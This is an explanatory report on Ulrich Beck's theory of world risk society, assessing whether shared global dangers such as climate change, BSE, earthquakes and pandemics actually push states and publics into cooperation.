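# World risk society and the cosmopolitan moment: do global dangers force states to cooperate?

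## Ulrich Beck and the idea of a world risk society

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) gave the name "world risk society" to a world whose politics centers on expected catastrophes that modern societies cause themselves and that no border stops. Climate change is the standard example, but Beck also had in mind nuclear accidents, financial collapse and terrorism. He argued that when people and governments who would rather have nothing to do with one another share a danger, they have little choice but to talk, and sometimes to act together. He called the opening that such a danger creates the "cosmopolitan moment". The idea bears on the old question in international relations of why states that would all gain from cooperating so often fail to do so.

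### Beck's life and books

Beck was born in May 1944 in Stolp, Pomerania (now Słupsk, Poland), and grew up in Hanover, according to the German broadcaster DW. He studied law in Freiburg for one term, then switched to sociology, philosophy, psychology and political science in Munich. He made his name in Germany with research on work and social inequality. According to LMU Munich's *Personal Data*, he held professorships in Münster, in Bamberg from 1981 to 1992 and then in Munich, with visiting posts in London and Paris. In 2011 he sat on the commission that advised the German government on nuclear energy and its alternatives. He died of a heart attack on 1 January 2015.

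Beck wrote the books that would make him famous while at Bamberg, though his colleagues there realised this only in hindsight, as Laszlo Vaskovics recalls in the University of Bamberg's *In Remembrance of Ulrich Beck*. The first was *Risikogesellschaft* (1986), translated into English as *Risk Society* (1992). It came out in the year of the Chernobyl reactor accident, shortly before it according to Social Science Space's *The Author of Risk Society* (2015), and the timing made Beck look like a prophet. He argued that industrial societies had begun to devote their political energy to dangers they had created themselves. Beck (1986) contrasted the risks Columbus took, which were personal and had a note of bravery, with nuclear fission and the storage of radioactive waste, which endanger all of humanity, including people who never chose the risk.

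That first book already included examples of damage that crosses borders, and over the next decade Beck made this his main subject. In 1996 he published an article titled "World Risk Society as Cosmopolitan Society?" (LMU Munich, 2017). *World Risk Society* (1999), a collection of his essays, opens with "The Cosmopolitan Manifesto". It never appeared in German. Beck found that too much had happened in the meantime for a light revision to work, so he wrote a new book, published in German in 2007 and in English in 2009 as *World at Risk*. Between these two books he developed the philosophical side of the argument in *The Cosmopolitan Vision* (German 2004, English 2006).

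Beck was still working on *The Metamorphosis of the World* (2016) when he died. A few weeks earlier he had sent a provisional version to his English publisher, according to the foreword by his wife and co-author, Beck-Gernsheim (*Die Geschichte eines unvollendeten Buches*). She, John Thompson and Albert Gröber filled the gaps in consultation with Beck's research group. In a review article also titled *The Metamorphosis of the World*, the sociologist Gabe Mythen writes that Beck had planned the book as the first volume of a trilogy. Mythen sees a change of emphasis in it. Beck's earlier theory dealt mostly with the harmful side effects of producing good things, whereas in the last book he looked for the beneficial side effects of bad ones, which he called "emancipatory catastrophism". One of his examples is Hurricane Katrina, which made American inequality visible as a moral scandal. Mythen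 is sympathetic, but he doubts whether Katrina or Beck's other American case, the New York waterfront, led to any measurable redistribution of wealth or security. The same doubt applies to Beck's claims about states, because shock is much easier to document than a lasting change in who does what.

### Risk and catastrophe

Beck gave the theory its most compact form in "Living in the World Risk Society", a lecture he delivered in London in 2006. The Barcelona institute CIDOB published it the next year as *Vivir en la sociedad del riesgo mundial*. In it, Beck (2007) distinguishes risk from catastrophe, which people confuse in everyday speech: "Risk means the anticipation of catastrophe." A terrorist attack is a risk for as long as people expect it. When the bomb goes off, the attack becomes a catastrophe, and the risk is now the next attack or the loss of civil liberties that may follow.

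An expected event can change behaviour even if it never happens. In August 2006 British police arrested men who planned to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. No aircraft exploded, but by November the European Union had restricted liquids in cabin baggage, and millions of passengers complied. This illustrates Beck's claim that it is irrelevant whether a society is objectively safer than others, because people who anticipate disaster feel compelled to act. The expectation must first become public through what he calls staging, in images, media reports and scenarios.

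If, as this distinction implies, expectation moves people to act, an exaggerated danger should move them as much as a real one, and a real danger that nobody pictures should not move them at all. Beck accepts this awkward consequence. He describes the definition of risk as a power game in which some actors have far more say than others over what counts as dangerous and for whom. So scientists' estimates of a danger's size are a poor guide to whether his mechanism will operate.

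In a later lecture, *Risk Society's 'Cosmopolitan Moment'*, Beck (2008) distinguishes unintended dangers from intended ones. Climate change and financial crises are side effects of activities that also bring benefits, and the benefits and harms fall on different people. Terrorists intend the harm they cause, which brings no benefits.

What makes a risk global, in both lectures, is a combination of three features.

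The causes and consequences of global risks are not confined to one place, which Beck calls de-localisation. *Risk Society* already gives the example of Norway and Sweden, which had hardly any pollution-intensive industry but whose forests were dying from other countries' emissions. In the lectures, Beck extends the idea from space to time and responsibility. Nuclear waste stays dangerous for so long that no one can determine when its effects will end, and in a financial crisis the chain of causes is too long for anyone to assign blame reliably.

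Beck argues that the consequences of global risks cannot be calculated. His example is CFCs, a family of chemicals once common as refrigerants. About 45 years passed between their discovery and 1974, when the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina hypothesized that they destroy the ozone layer. Beck writes that no one could have suspected this at the start, so no one could have put a probability on it. He draws on the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1937 distinguished improbable events from matters for which there is no scientific basis for any probability, such as the price of copper in twenty years.

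The damage from global risks cannot be compensated. Industrial societies learned to live with accidents partly because insurers or courts could compensate the victims, at least with money. Once the climate has changed irreversibly, no one can pay for the damage or restore what was lost. The French scholar François Ewald, whom Beck follows on this point, argues that compensation then gives way to precaution, and governments try to prevent harms whose existence nobody has yet proved.

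Incalculability is the weakest of these features. Climate scientists attach ranges and likelihoods to future warming, and other researchers could test Rowland and Molina's hypothesis once it was proposed. Much of what Beck calls incalculable in principle is incalculable only for a time or only at the extremes. The word fits better when a technology is new and its worst uses have no precedent. Beck discussed such technologies in the 2006 lecture, warning that artificial intelligence, genetic engineering and communications technology would together undermine the state's monopoly on force unless governments soon took effective global measures.

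### Cosmopolitanism and cosmopolitization

Beck uses the word "cosmopolitan" in two senses, and his argument moves from one to the other. In one sense, cosmopolitanism is an ideal, the belief that all human beings belong to one community and owe each other recognition. The Stoics of Greek and Roman antiquity taught that people share in reason and are therefore fellow citizens, whichever city they live in. Immanuel Kant gave the ideal a legal form in his 1795 essay on perpetual peace, with a right of strangers not to meet with hostility when they arrive in another country. In *The Cosmopolitan Society and its Enemies*, Beck (2002) summarizes Kant's view of a cosmopolitan as a citizen of two worlds, the cosmos and the polis.

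Beck defines cosmopolitization (also translated as "cosmopolitanization") as globalization from within: the world enters national societies and changes their work, food, families, fears and politics. This happens to people whatever they believe, so a person's life can become cosmopolitan without their loyalties changing. In *The Cosmopolitan Vision*, Beck (2006) describes a Danish businessman he met on a flight to Helsinki. The man called himself a global citizen, spoke fluent English everywhere he went, and ate Indian food in China and French food in India. He had also just joined a movement to restrict immigration to Denmark.

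Beck knew that the gap was a problem for him. In 2002 he warned scholars not to confuse the study of cosmopolitization with "wishful thinking", and he saw no necessary connection between the process and the rise of people with a cosmopolitan outlook. He counted the new nationalisms as reactions to cosmopolitization, since people who want to shut out foreign influences have usually already encountered them. Interdependence is therefore the part of the theory that needs the least defending, and the dispute is over how people respond to it.

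Beck thought most social scientists miss the process because of what he called methodological nationalism, the habit of taking the nation-state as the natural unit of study and treating society as something contained within it. An investigator who used only Swedish data to study Sweden's dying forests would find the dead trees but not what killed them. Beck compared states that try to manage global risks alone, as well as sociologists, to a drunk who looks for his wallet under a street lamp because there is light there, even though he knows he lost it somewhere else.

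### The thesis

Beck argues that modern societies produce dangers that no country can keep out and none can manage alone. When enough people expect a catastrophe, the expectation forces camps, parties and nations that otherwise ignore or oppose one another to communicate. Shared risk makes distant strangers part of each other's lives, which travel and sympathy had not done. The expectation also discredits institutions that promised security and failed to provide it, and it gives governments and citizens' movements new legitimacy, because they can claim to act for an endangered humanity. States then discover that they serve their national interests best by binding themselves to others, which Beck calls cosmopolitan realpolitik. The result is a chance of a new political beginning across borders, which people did not seek and may waste.

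In the 2006 lecture, Beck divides this cosmopolitan moment into six components: involuntary enlightenment, enforced communication across all differences and borders, the political power of catharsis, enforced cosmopolitanism, risk as a wake-up call in the face of the failure of government, and the possibility of alternative government in a globalised world.

Beck's claim is in places very strong. He wrote in 2008 that perceived risks to humanity could do what neither the proletariat nor the Enlightenment had done, and create a "global community of fate" that would demolish the walls between nations. But the same sentence ends with the reservation "at least for a global moment in time and beyond democracy". Elsewhere he lists denial and apathy as alternatives to transformation, and grants that shared danger may also inspire xenophobia and a retreat into the nation. These reservations make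 the theory more plausible but harder to test, because if cooperation confirms it and it also allows for denial, no outcome counts against it. Testing it therefore requires deciding in advance what would count as cooperation, and how much of it Beck's claim requires.

### Degrees of cooperation and the test of cause

Beck offers no scale for this. The one below is this report's own, and it has four degrees.

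1. **Contact.** Parties that avoided each other begin to talk or to help. After the earthquakes of 1999 Greeks and Turks sent each other rescue teams.
2. **Common statement.** Governments agree on a text that binds none of them. At the UN conference in Stockholm in 1972 they adopted a declaration of principles on the human environment.
3. **Binding commitment.** States accept legal duties that limit what they may do. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 they undertook to cut their production and use of CFCs.
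4. **Shared authority.** States let a common body take decisions that bind them. In 1951 six West European countries agreed to place their coal and steel industries under a joint High Authority.

Different parts of Beck's argument require different degrees of cooperation. Contact is enough for enforced communication, and he is hard to refute on that point, since enemies who share a danger do usually end up talking. His claims about demolished walls and about states regaining power by binding themselves require at least the third degree. The scale measures only the form of cooperation, and a binding treaty that requires very little may achieve less than a loose understanding that everyone keeps. Beck would also have objected that counting what governments sign again captures only the cooperation that is easy to see, and misses that of protest movements, cities and companies. That is a fair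 warning, but he also made claims about "quarrelling nations", and those have to be judged by what nations do.

Even close cooperation is weak evidence that global dangers force states to cooperate if something else brought them together. Governments also cooperate for trade or prestige, to please an ally, or to keep a rival from writing the rules, and they often describe such deals as responses to a common danger. The evidence therefore has to show that the danger caused the cooperation. To judge this, we need to know whether the cooperation began after the danger became a public concern, whether the parties would have had reason to do the same thing without it, and whether they cooperated on the danger itself or on something more convenient.

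Greece and Turkey are a good test of these questions because Beck himself cites them. Two earthquakes, he says, reconciled enemies who had been feuding for 180 years, and he quotes a Turkish television reporter in Athens who marvelled that tears had become the two peoples' common language. The earthquakes struck Turkey in August 1999 and Athens in September. But the two foreign ministers, İsmail Cem and George Papandreou, had already opened talks earlier that summer, in the aftermath of the war in Kosovo, on subjects such as tourism, trade and the environment. One can safely credit the earthquakes only with a change in public mood, which made it easier for both governments to continue what they had started. In December Greece dropped its objection to Turkey's candidacy for the European Union, partly in its own interests. The example also fits poorly with Beck's own definitions. An earthquake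 has a natural cause, and it is a catastrophe that has already happened. He insisted in 2008 that the anticipation of catastrophe, never the catastrophe itself, opens the cosmopolitan moment, so the reconciliation is at best a related case.

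## How the expectation of disaster creates a public across borders

According to Beck, governments will feel no pressure to cooperate until people in different countries see that a danger affects them and begin to argue about what to do. He thought these people could form a public without common descent or territory, even if they disliked each other.

### How a danger becomes a common argument

The crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease, illustrates the steps. Beck cites it as a danger that neither national governments nor the European Union could manage. Someone first has to stage the danger, but for years British officials made a show of denying it. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. Beck mentions ministers who make such gestures and argues that they backfire, because once a government has promised complete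 safety, people take every new doubt as a breach of their rights. In March 1996 the government told Parliament that BSE was the likely cause of a fatal brain disease in young people.

People far from the infected herds then began to see themselves as affected. Beef sales fell in Germany, where vets had found hardly any cases, and Germans who had never thought about British farming wanted to know what British farmers fed their cows. Finally, people in several countries began to argue about the same decisions. The EU banned exports of British beef, British ministers denounced the ban, and in May John Major's government began to obstruct EU business in protest. The people arguing formed a public across borders. Beck expects such a public to be quarrelsome, since he holds that a global debate grows out of disagreement over the consequences of decisions.

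Most people see distant dangers only on a screen, which may limit how much those dangers affect them. Beck's *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* (2009) responds to an objection from the media scholar Kevin Robins, who studied television coverage of the Gulf War. Robins thought that the screen lets viewers feel a shock without making them responsible for anything. Beck replied that this is only half right, because the shock also makes distant people seem close and presses viewers to take a moral position. But viewers can take a position without acting on it.

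### Dewey's publics and Habermas's

Beck borrowed his account of how publics form from the American philosopher John Dewey, who published *The Public and its Problems* in 1927. Dewey distinguished actions that affect only the participants from actions that also affect other people. A conversation between two people is private unless they are plotting something that will harm others. A public consists of the people whom others' actions affect indirectly, but seriously enough that someone needs to control the consequences. Dewey's example is the blood feud. An injury and the revenge for it once concerned only two parties, but their relatives joined in, and the quarrel could last for generations. The people who suffered from the feud but had not started it became a public, which introduced ways of settling such quarrels and chose officials to enforce them.

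Beck concludes from this that people are indifferent to decisions themselves and become agitated only when they notice the consequences and start talking about them. Because consequences cross borders, publics should too. The perception of risk, he writes, "creates a public sphere across all boundaries", and the more present a threat is in the media, the more easily it crosses them.

Dewey himself was less hopeful. He thought the First World War had proved that the actions of a few people could affect the whole world, yet no political organization of that size existed. American farmers had expanded production during the war, as politicians urged them to, and fell into debt when prices collapsed, but they could not trace their losses to the causes. Dewey argued that a public can organize itself only if its members perceive the consequences and can set up agencies to control them. Beck emphasizes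 the first condition and says little about the second. The victims of a feud lived in one community and could appoint judges. A public that spans borders has no officials of its own, so it has to persuade national governments, which answer to other people as well.

Beck also contrasted his idea with the best-known theory of the public sphere, by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In 1962 Habermas described the coffee houses and salons of the eighteenth century, where private citizens discussed public affairs, in principle as equals. In Beck's summary, such a public sphere presupposes that everyone concerned has an equal chance to participate and accepts the principles of rational discussion. Beck's "threat publics" meet neither condition. Fear draws people into them, and they involve false alarms, misunderstandings and hatred. He admits that images of catastrophe "do not produce cool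 heads". But almost anyone can enter a threat public, including people who would never have got into a salon, and almost any subject can come up.

The two theories conflict less than Beck suggests. Habermas offers a standard for judging whether the outcome of a debate deserves acceptance, while Beck describes how a subject gets onto the agenda. A threat public can be very good at putting a subject on the agenda and still be useless for judging the outcome. In 1996 European governments could not ignore BSE because shoppers were frightened, but that fear could not settle whether a worldwide export ban was the right response. Beck saw part of this problem. Following the communication scholar Charles Husband, he accepted that a voice counts for little unless others also have a duty to listen and understand, and that nobody can listen to everyone at once.

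### Katrina and involuntary enlightenment

Beck's main example of how a threat public can teach people something is the hurricane that flooded New Orleans in August 2005. He calls this involuntary enlightenment because nobody intended it. He says that American television normally avoids pictures of poor people but showed little else for days, and that viewers everywhere learned that the city's black districts had been destroyed because the people living there were socially vulnerable. In Beck's view, no social movement, political party or sociologist could have achieved this.

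Viewers saw the same pictures but drew different lessons from them. *Two-in-Three Critical of Bush's Relief Efforts* (Pew Research Center, 2005) reports a survey of 1,000 Americans taken about a week after the storm. Among black respondents, 71 percent said the disaster showed that racial inequality remained a major problem in the country, while 56 percent of white respondents said this was not a particularly important lesson. The storm made Americans argue about race and the role of government, but "enlightenment" is too strong a word for its effect, since most white respondents rejected the supposed lesson.

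Beck is more careful about the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. He notes that people donated on an unprecedented scale, but also that news outlets sorted the victims by nationality and that Western media hardly reported many other disasters. Media coverage heavily influences which strangers a threat public takes an interest in.

### Catharsis and disaster diplomacy

Beck then makes the bolder claim that shared suffering can purge old hatreds, which he calls political catharsis. His leading example is the Greek and Turkish earthquakes of 1999, which killed more than 17,000 people in Turkey and 143 in Greece. The emotion that followed was undoubtedly real. According to *Greece-Turkey Disaster Diplomacy from Disaster Risk Reduction*, people queued to give money, clothes and blood, and some offered their kidneys. The Greek newspaper *Ta Nea* declared "We all are Turks". That October, AIM's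 *"People's Diplomacy" Spearhead of Greek-Turkish Rapprochement* (1999) quoted a Greek newspaper report that the country's most famous basketball coach, who had once talked of crushing the Turks' heads, was going to lead his team into a Turkish arena behind a banner for peace and friendship.

It is much less clear that the emotion changed what the governments did. A small field of research called disaster diplomacy studies whether disasters reduce conflict between states, and the Greek-Turkish case helped to found it. Ker-Lindsay's *Greek-Turkish rapprochement* (2000) disputes the popular view that the earthquakes caused the thaw, because high-level diplomacy came first. The foreign ministers, Cem and Papandreou, exchanged letters in May and June, and by July their officials had begun cautious talks in a working group. According to AIM's *Greek-Turkish Amazing Rapprochement*, Papandreou also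 said in that period that members of Greece's Muslim minority were free to call themselves Turks, and a newspaper in Ankara ran the headline "Bravo Yorgos!" Some researchers date the change of course to 1996, when the two countries nearly went to war over a pair of uninhabited islets. Ker-Lindsay accepts that disasters have a "multiplying and legitimising effect" on diplomacy already under way.

Two earlier earthquakes support this reading. *Turkish-Greek Relations (2023)* records that Greece also sent rescue teams and aid after the Turkish earthquakes of 1992 and 1995. No reconciliation followed, and the two countries nearly went to war over the islets only months after the second earthquake. The difference in 1999 was that two ministers were already looking for an agreement. The 2004 tsunami allows another comparison because it hit two countries with long separatist conflicts. In Aceh,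 Indonesia, the government and the separatists had been in contact about new talks before the wave struck, and they signed a peace agreement in August 2005. In Sri Lanka, a ceasefire had been in force since 2002, but the government and the Tamil Tigers quarrelled over the distribution of aid and went back to war in 2006.

Ilan Kelman, who has studied many such cases, thinks that a thaw after a disaster is rare and that hoping for one can do harm. In Diplomatic Courier's *A friend in need temporarily*, he argues that in 1999 the public and the media pushed for quick results, which put at risk talks already under way. If he is right, a threat public can hinder the diplomacy that Beck expects it to promote.

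Greece and Turkey cooperated much more after the 1999 earthquakes, but almost all of this cooperation was on subjects that were easy to agree on. Before 1999 they had signed only 19 bilateral agreements, ten of them in the 1920s and 1930s. In the next ten years they signed dozens, and their trade grew about sixfold. Cooperation on disasters themselves went more slowly. The ministers announced a joint disaster response unit soon after the earthquakes and signed a protocol in 2001, but the unit held its first live exercise in December 2010, with 15 Greek and 10 Turkish rescuers. Both countries offered to run a tsunami warning centre for the eastern Mediterranean, but neither shared the online data from its automatic tide gauges. An EU programme for the border region collapsed after Turkey objected to the term "cross-border". If fear of another earthquake had driven the rapprochement, one would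 expect disaster protection to have come first and trade later.

The mood did not last. The National's *Could Turkey's conservative turn roil the suddenly calm Aegean* (2024) dates its end to about 2011, when Turkish officials began to challenge Greek and Cypriot claims at sea. A second wave of sympathy followed the 2023 earthquake that killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey, but To Vima's *Earthquake Diplomacy* notes that the unsettled Aegean dispute still limits trust between the two countries. Mert Uzuner (2025), in *Eastern Mediterranean and Limits of Disaster Diplomacy in Greek-Turkish Relations*, likewise finds it hard to speak of success on the main disagreements after decades of talks. Catharsis improved public feeling but did not move the two governments on the most important issues.

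### Worry, willingness to pay and influence

Beck's theory is about dangers that people expect, so opinion surveys on climate change and AI are more directly relevant to it than the publics that form after earthquakes and hurricanes. It is easy to confuse three questions: whether people in many countries share a worry, whether they would pay to reduce the danger, and whether their governments take notice.

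The broadest evidence on climate comes from *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva, Chopra and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries through the Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022. Of these, 89 percent said their national government should do more to fight global warming, and 86 percent said people in their country should try to fight it. When asked whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to help fight it, 69 percent said yes and another 6 percent said they would give less. People in poorer countries were generally more willing to give than people in rich ones.

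Andre and colleagues also asked respondents what share of their compatriots would give 1 percent. The average guess was 43 percent, far below the true figure. This underestimate matters more for Beck's theory than the high totals do, because in his account people become a public by talking to one another about a danger. Most people did not know that most others agreed with them, even within their own country, so they shared an opinion but had not yet formed a public in Dewey's sense.

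People also say that they want the cooperation Beck predicts. *Peoples' Climate Vote 2024* (UN Development Programme, 2024) surveyed more than 73,000 people in 77 countries. Some 80 percent wanted stronger climate action from their government, and 86 percent wanted countries to set aside their geopolitical differences and work together on climate change. The question about working together did not ask what respondents' countries should concede to a rival, or who should concede first, so the answers are weaker evidence of a cosmopolitan public of billions than they first appear.

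Support for climate policy shrinks when people see a price. Switzerland is an unusually good test because its citizens vote on individual laws. In June 2021, 51.6 percent of voters rejected a climate law that would have raised the maximum levy on heating fuels and added a charge to air tickets. Two years later, 59.1 percent approved a law that set a target of net-zero emissions by 2050 and relied on subsidies instead of new taxes. The more obvious explanation is that the second law's costs were less visible, not that voters had become more worried about their glaciers. This is a reason for caution about the 69 percent in the global survey, since respondents did not have to pay.

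Worry about AI is common but less settled. *How People Around the World View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that across 25 countries, a median of 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 42 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 percent were mostly excited. Support for regulation is broader than worry. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that about 70 percent thought AI needed regulation and 76 percent expected international laws and regulation. Both surveys predate the AI incidents of 2026, which may have raised these figures.

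Here too, people can want rules without agreeing on who should make them. Across the countries Pew surveyed, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. So in most of these countries, the public had least confidence in the two states that build the most advanced systems. This distrust could make people want a binding agreement, but it could equally make them doubt that anyone would keep it.

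A cross-border public's influence on decisions seems to depend on what it can withhold, such as votes. On 15 February 2003 millions of people in hundreds of cities demonstrated against the coming invasion of Iraq. Habermas and the French philosopher Jacques Derrida saw the demonstrations as a sign that a European public was forming. Beck argued that the United Nations and the governments that opposed the war gained credibility by refusing to support it. But the demonstrators in Rome, Madrid and Berlin had no vote in the United States, which led the invasion five weeks later.

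The protest against the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, went differently. In 1995 the British government allowed Shell to sink the buoy in the Atlantic. Greenpeace activists occupied it, television carried the pictures, and German motorists boycotted Shell's petrol stations until the company gave up the plan. Three years later the states bordering the North-East Atlantic banned the dumping of most such installations at sea. This is close to an ideal case for Beck, who called the consumer a "sleeping giant", because people in one country changed a decision taken in another and a binding commitment followed. The protest also had the faults of a threat public, since Greenpeace had greatly overstated the amount of oil on board and later apologised. The motorists succeeded because they could easily punish Shell by buying petrol elsewhere, whereas few people can put similar pressure on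 a foreign government over its energy policy.

### Denial, risk cultures and fading attention

According to Beck, some people who perceive a global danger respond with denial or apathy instead of joining a public. Denial increases the danger, because people who refuse to believe in it do nothing to prevent it. Beck traces apathy partly to "tragic individualization". When experts contradict each other and governments fail, people have to decide for themselves on questions such as whether genetically modified food is safe, though they lack the knowledge and no longer trust those who have it. The climate survey by Andre and colleagues suggests another cause. People who expected others to contribute were more willing to contribute themselves, so the widespread underestimate of other people's willingness may keep some people passive.

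Those who do respond may fear different things, in which case a common danger divides them instead of uniting them. Beck called this a "clash of risk cultures", adapting Samuel Huntington's "clash of civilizations", and took his example from within the West. In the 2000s, Europeans worried about climate change and Americans about terrorism, and each thought the other hysterical. He compared these beliefs to religions, because belief decides how real a danger seems when science cannot calculate it.

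The difference over climate has lasted. *Climate Change Remains Top Global Threat Across 19-Country Survey* (Pew Research Center, 2022) reports that a median of 75 percent called climate change a major threat to their country, compared with 54 percent in the United States. The national figure hides a wider gap between parties, since 78 percent of Democrats but only 23 percent of Republicans held this view. Beck criticized other sociologists for treating nations as units but did so himself when he wrote about Europeans and Americans, though he once added the caution "if one can speak in such blanket terms".

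Risk cultures also change, which Beck called the conversion effect. His example was the United States, which had dismissed European pessimism but began spreading its own after the attacks of 11 September 2001. AI has since changed the pattern again. In Pew's 2025 survey, Americans were among the most worried people surveyed, with 50 percent more concerned than excited about AI. The share was the same in Italy but only 16 percent in South Korea. A clash of risk cultures may therefore end, but any consensus will also be temporary.

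The theory's most serious limit is that, as Beck concedes, the perception of global risk has power "only for a short time", because political action in its name is legitimate only as long as the media pay attention. In his 2008 lecture, for example, he announces that the financial crisis has destroyed the free-market creed overnight, but a few pages later he admits that governments had rescued their banks one by one, discussing the rescues with each other but hardly coordinating them.

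In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, the economists Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) measured how news coverage affects American disaster relief. They studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002, using the fact that some coincide with events that crowd them off the news. A disaster during the Olympic Games had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of American relief. This supports Beck's view that coverage moves governments to act, even on behalf of foreigners, but it also means that help depends on what else is in the news.

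Dewey had noticed the same thing in American cities in the 1920s, where people became intensely interested in the trams or the food markets for a while and then lost interest. Only what officials write down while people are paying attention lasts after they stop. The Greek and Turkish ministers could do this because they had a working group in place before the earthquakes. Their protocol on the rescue unit renewed automatically every five years, whether or not the public was still interested.

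## Who belongs to a community of shared danger

A public that forms around a danger dissolves when people lose interest, but a community lasts longer because its members believe they owe each other something whether or not the subject is in the news. During the BSE crisis, German shoppers argued about British farming, but few of them thought they owed British farmers anything. After 1990, West German taxpayers paid to rebuild East Germany, and although many grumbled, few denied that East Germans had a claim on them. Beck's argument requires a bond more like the one between West and East Germans, because no government can spend its citizens' money on foreigners' safety for long unless the citizens accept that the foreigners have such a claim.

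### The end of the distant other

Beck argues that global dangers make it impossible to keep distant strangers out of one's own life. In *Methodological Cosmopolitanism*, Beck (2013) describes climate change as a story that connects people who use electric toothbrushes in the United States, couples in Europe and Japan who quarrel about what they consume, and victims of floods and droughts in India and Bangladesh. He calls this "coercive inclusion" because nobody asked the toothbrush users whether they wanted to be connected to people in Bangladesh. In his view, even climate sceptics take part, because disputing the story confirms its importance.

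The strangers may also be much closer. Beck and Levy (2013), in *Cosmopolitanized Nations*, point to the women who leave poorer countries to look after the children and elderly parents of middle-class families elsewhere. The "global other" works in these families' homes, even if they never think about world politics.

Beck shows that distant people are part of the same chain of causes, but this leaves open whether they also count morally or have a say in decisions. A family can depend on its nanny, pay her badly and vote for the party that wants to cancel her visa. A farmer in Bangladesh lives with the effects of American emissions but has no vote in American elections.

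Beck (2016) argues in *Varieties of Second Modernity and the Cosmopolitan Vision*, a lecture he gave in Nagoya in 2010, that people can exclude strangers from moral concern only as long as they avoid looking at them. He says national borders make most of the world's inequality politically invisible. A wage gap between two equally qualified people causes a political dispute only if they share a standard of comparison, for instance because they are citizens of the same country or work for the same company. As ideas of equality and human rights spread, people apply the same standard across borders, and looking away becomes harder to justify. Migrants who take rich democracies at their word on human rights expose the contradiction when they arrive at a fortified border. Beck explains well why borders embarrass liberal governments, but European governments have built much more border fence since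 his lecture, so the embarrassment evidently has not stopped them.

### Imagined communities

Beck borrowed an idea from Benedict Anderson, a historian of nationalism, to explain how strangers might come to feel they belong together. In 1983 Anderson described the nation as an "imagined community", because its members never meet most of their compatriots but still think of them as fellows. Newspapers helped to create this feeling, because each reader knew that thousands of others were reading the same news on the same morning.

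Beck and Levy apply this to global danger. If print could turn villagers into Frenchmen, television and the internet might create "imagined cosmopolitan collectivities" of people who know that the same risk threatens them. Critics often object that feelings produced by the media are too superficial to hold a community together. Beck and Levy reply that national feeling, which the same critics regard as authentic, also arose through media. This strong reply refutes the idea that solidarity must stop at the border because people cannot feel anything for people they will never meet.

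However, the comparison leaves out the role of state institutions in making nations. National states ran schools, collected taxes, drafted soldiers and paid pensions. They could enforce the duties that compatriots owed one another, even on people who felt no fellowship, whereas nobody collects taxes on behalf of a global risk community.

Beck and Levy also argue that people come together with distant others because of their own "most pressing interest in survival". They think the "good Samaritan effect", in which people help a suffering stranger out of neighbourly love, is not sufficient. This makes the theory more realistic, but it changes who belongs. An interest in survival gives people a reason to care about those who can harm them, such as the citizens of a country with high emissions, but much less reason to care about those whom they harm. A Bangladeshi farmer whose fields turn salty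 threatens nobody in Munich. If he has a claim on people there, it is because they helped to cause his loss, and that is the kind of moral argument Beck and Levy wanted to do without.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a severe test of the idea, because the danger reached nearly every country within months and governments could share the remedy. Health officials repeated that no one was safe until everyone was safe, which summarizes Beck and Levy's argument. Within most rich countries, governments offered the first vaccines free to nurses, the old and the sick, whatever their income. They did not apply this rule between countries. COVAX, which the World Health Organization and its partners set up in 2020 to distribute vaccines more fairly, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered its billionth only in January 2022. By then fewer than one in ten Africans had completed a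 first course, while healthy adults in rich countries were getting boosters. Rich countries did donate hundreds of millions of doses, so they did not exclude people elsewhere entirely, but they mostly donated after securing their own supplies. The order in which people got vaccines therefore reflected fairly accurately whom governments treated as part of their community.

### The search for communities of climate risk

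Beck wanted to find out whether such communities existed, and he proposed a research programme on them with three younger sociologists, Anders Blok, David Tyfield and Joy Zhang. *Cosmopolitan communities of climate risk* (Beck, Blok and colleagues, 2013) asked how and where people were imagining and creating them, and gave short examples from Europe and East Asia. The European Research Council funded a larger project, CosmoClimate. *Cosmopolitan Risk Communities*, a plan from FMSH, the Paris foundation where Beck also held a post, lists three subjects: how world cinema stages global risk, how inequality and power between countries develop at climate summits, and how climate communities form. Beck died before he could complete the programme.

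Tyfield and Blok, in *Doing Methodological Cosmopolitanism in a Mobile World*, explain that the project studied Europe and East Asia partly because the two regions matter for trade and emissions. But Beck's sociology also had a following in both, and the prospects for living together well looked better between them than between Europe and the Middle East. They concede that this was not necessarily the hardest or most pressing case. If the researchers found a community linking Copenhagen and Yokohama, that would be weak evidence of one linking Copenhagen and Karachi.

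The most systematic of the studies, *World port cities as cosmopolitan risk community* (Blok and Tschötschel, 2016), mapped the climate policy experiments of 16 major port cities in the two regions. Blok and Tschötschel compared when the cities began, how much they did, what they prioritized and how they governed the work, and found that their policies were substantially similar. They attribute this to a shared picture of the risks and opportunities of climate change, which circulates through networks of local governments, international organizations, insurance companies and campaign groups. They see in it a "new urban–cosmopolitan realism".

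Similar policies are weak evidence of obligation. Port cities face the same rising sea and deal with the same insurers, so they would probably adopt similar measures even if they disliked one another. Blok and Tschötschel compared what each city did at home, which leaves open what any of them would do for another. It would be better evidence if Rotterdam's council paid for flood defences in a poorer port that had nothing to offer in return. Tyfield and Blok's examples, which include Hong Kong, Singapore, Rotterdam and Hamburg, are all rich cities. They add that these ports press more peripheral cities to cooperate and compete over "green" policy. This suggests a club of leading cities that exchange expertise and set the standard for the rest. Even *Urban Climate Risk Communities*, an essay on East Asian cities written in Beck's honour, presents them only as a potential source of solidarity.

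The project's researchers also visited cities to observe climate policy and talk to the people involved. Tyfield and Blok report that urban climate projects tend to take shape among small elites with limited accountability to residents or to anyone abroad. But they found that more citizens took part in Seoul than in Hong Kong, where climate policy remained largely a technical matter.

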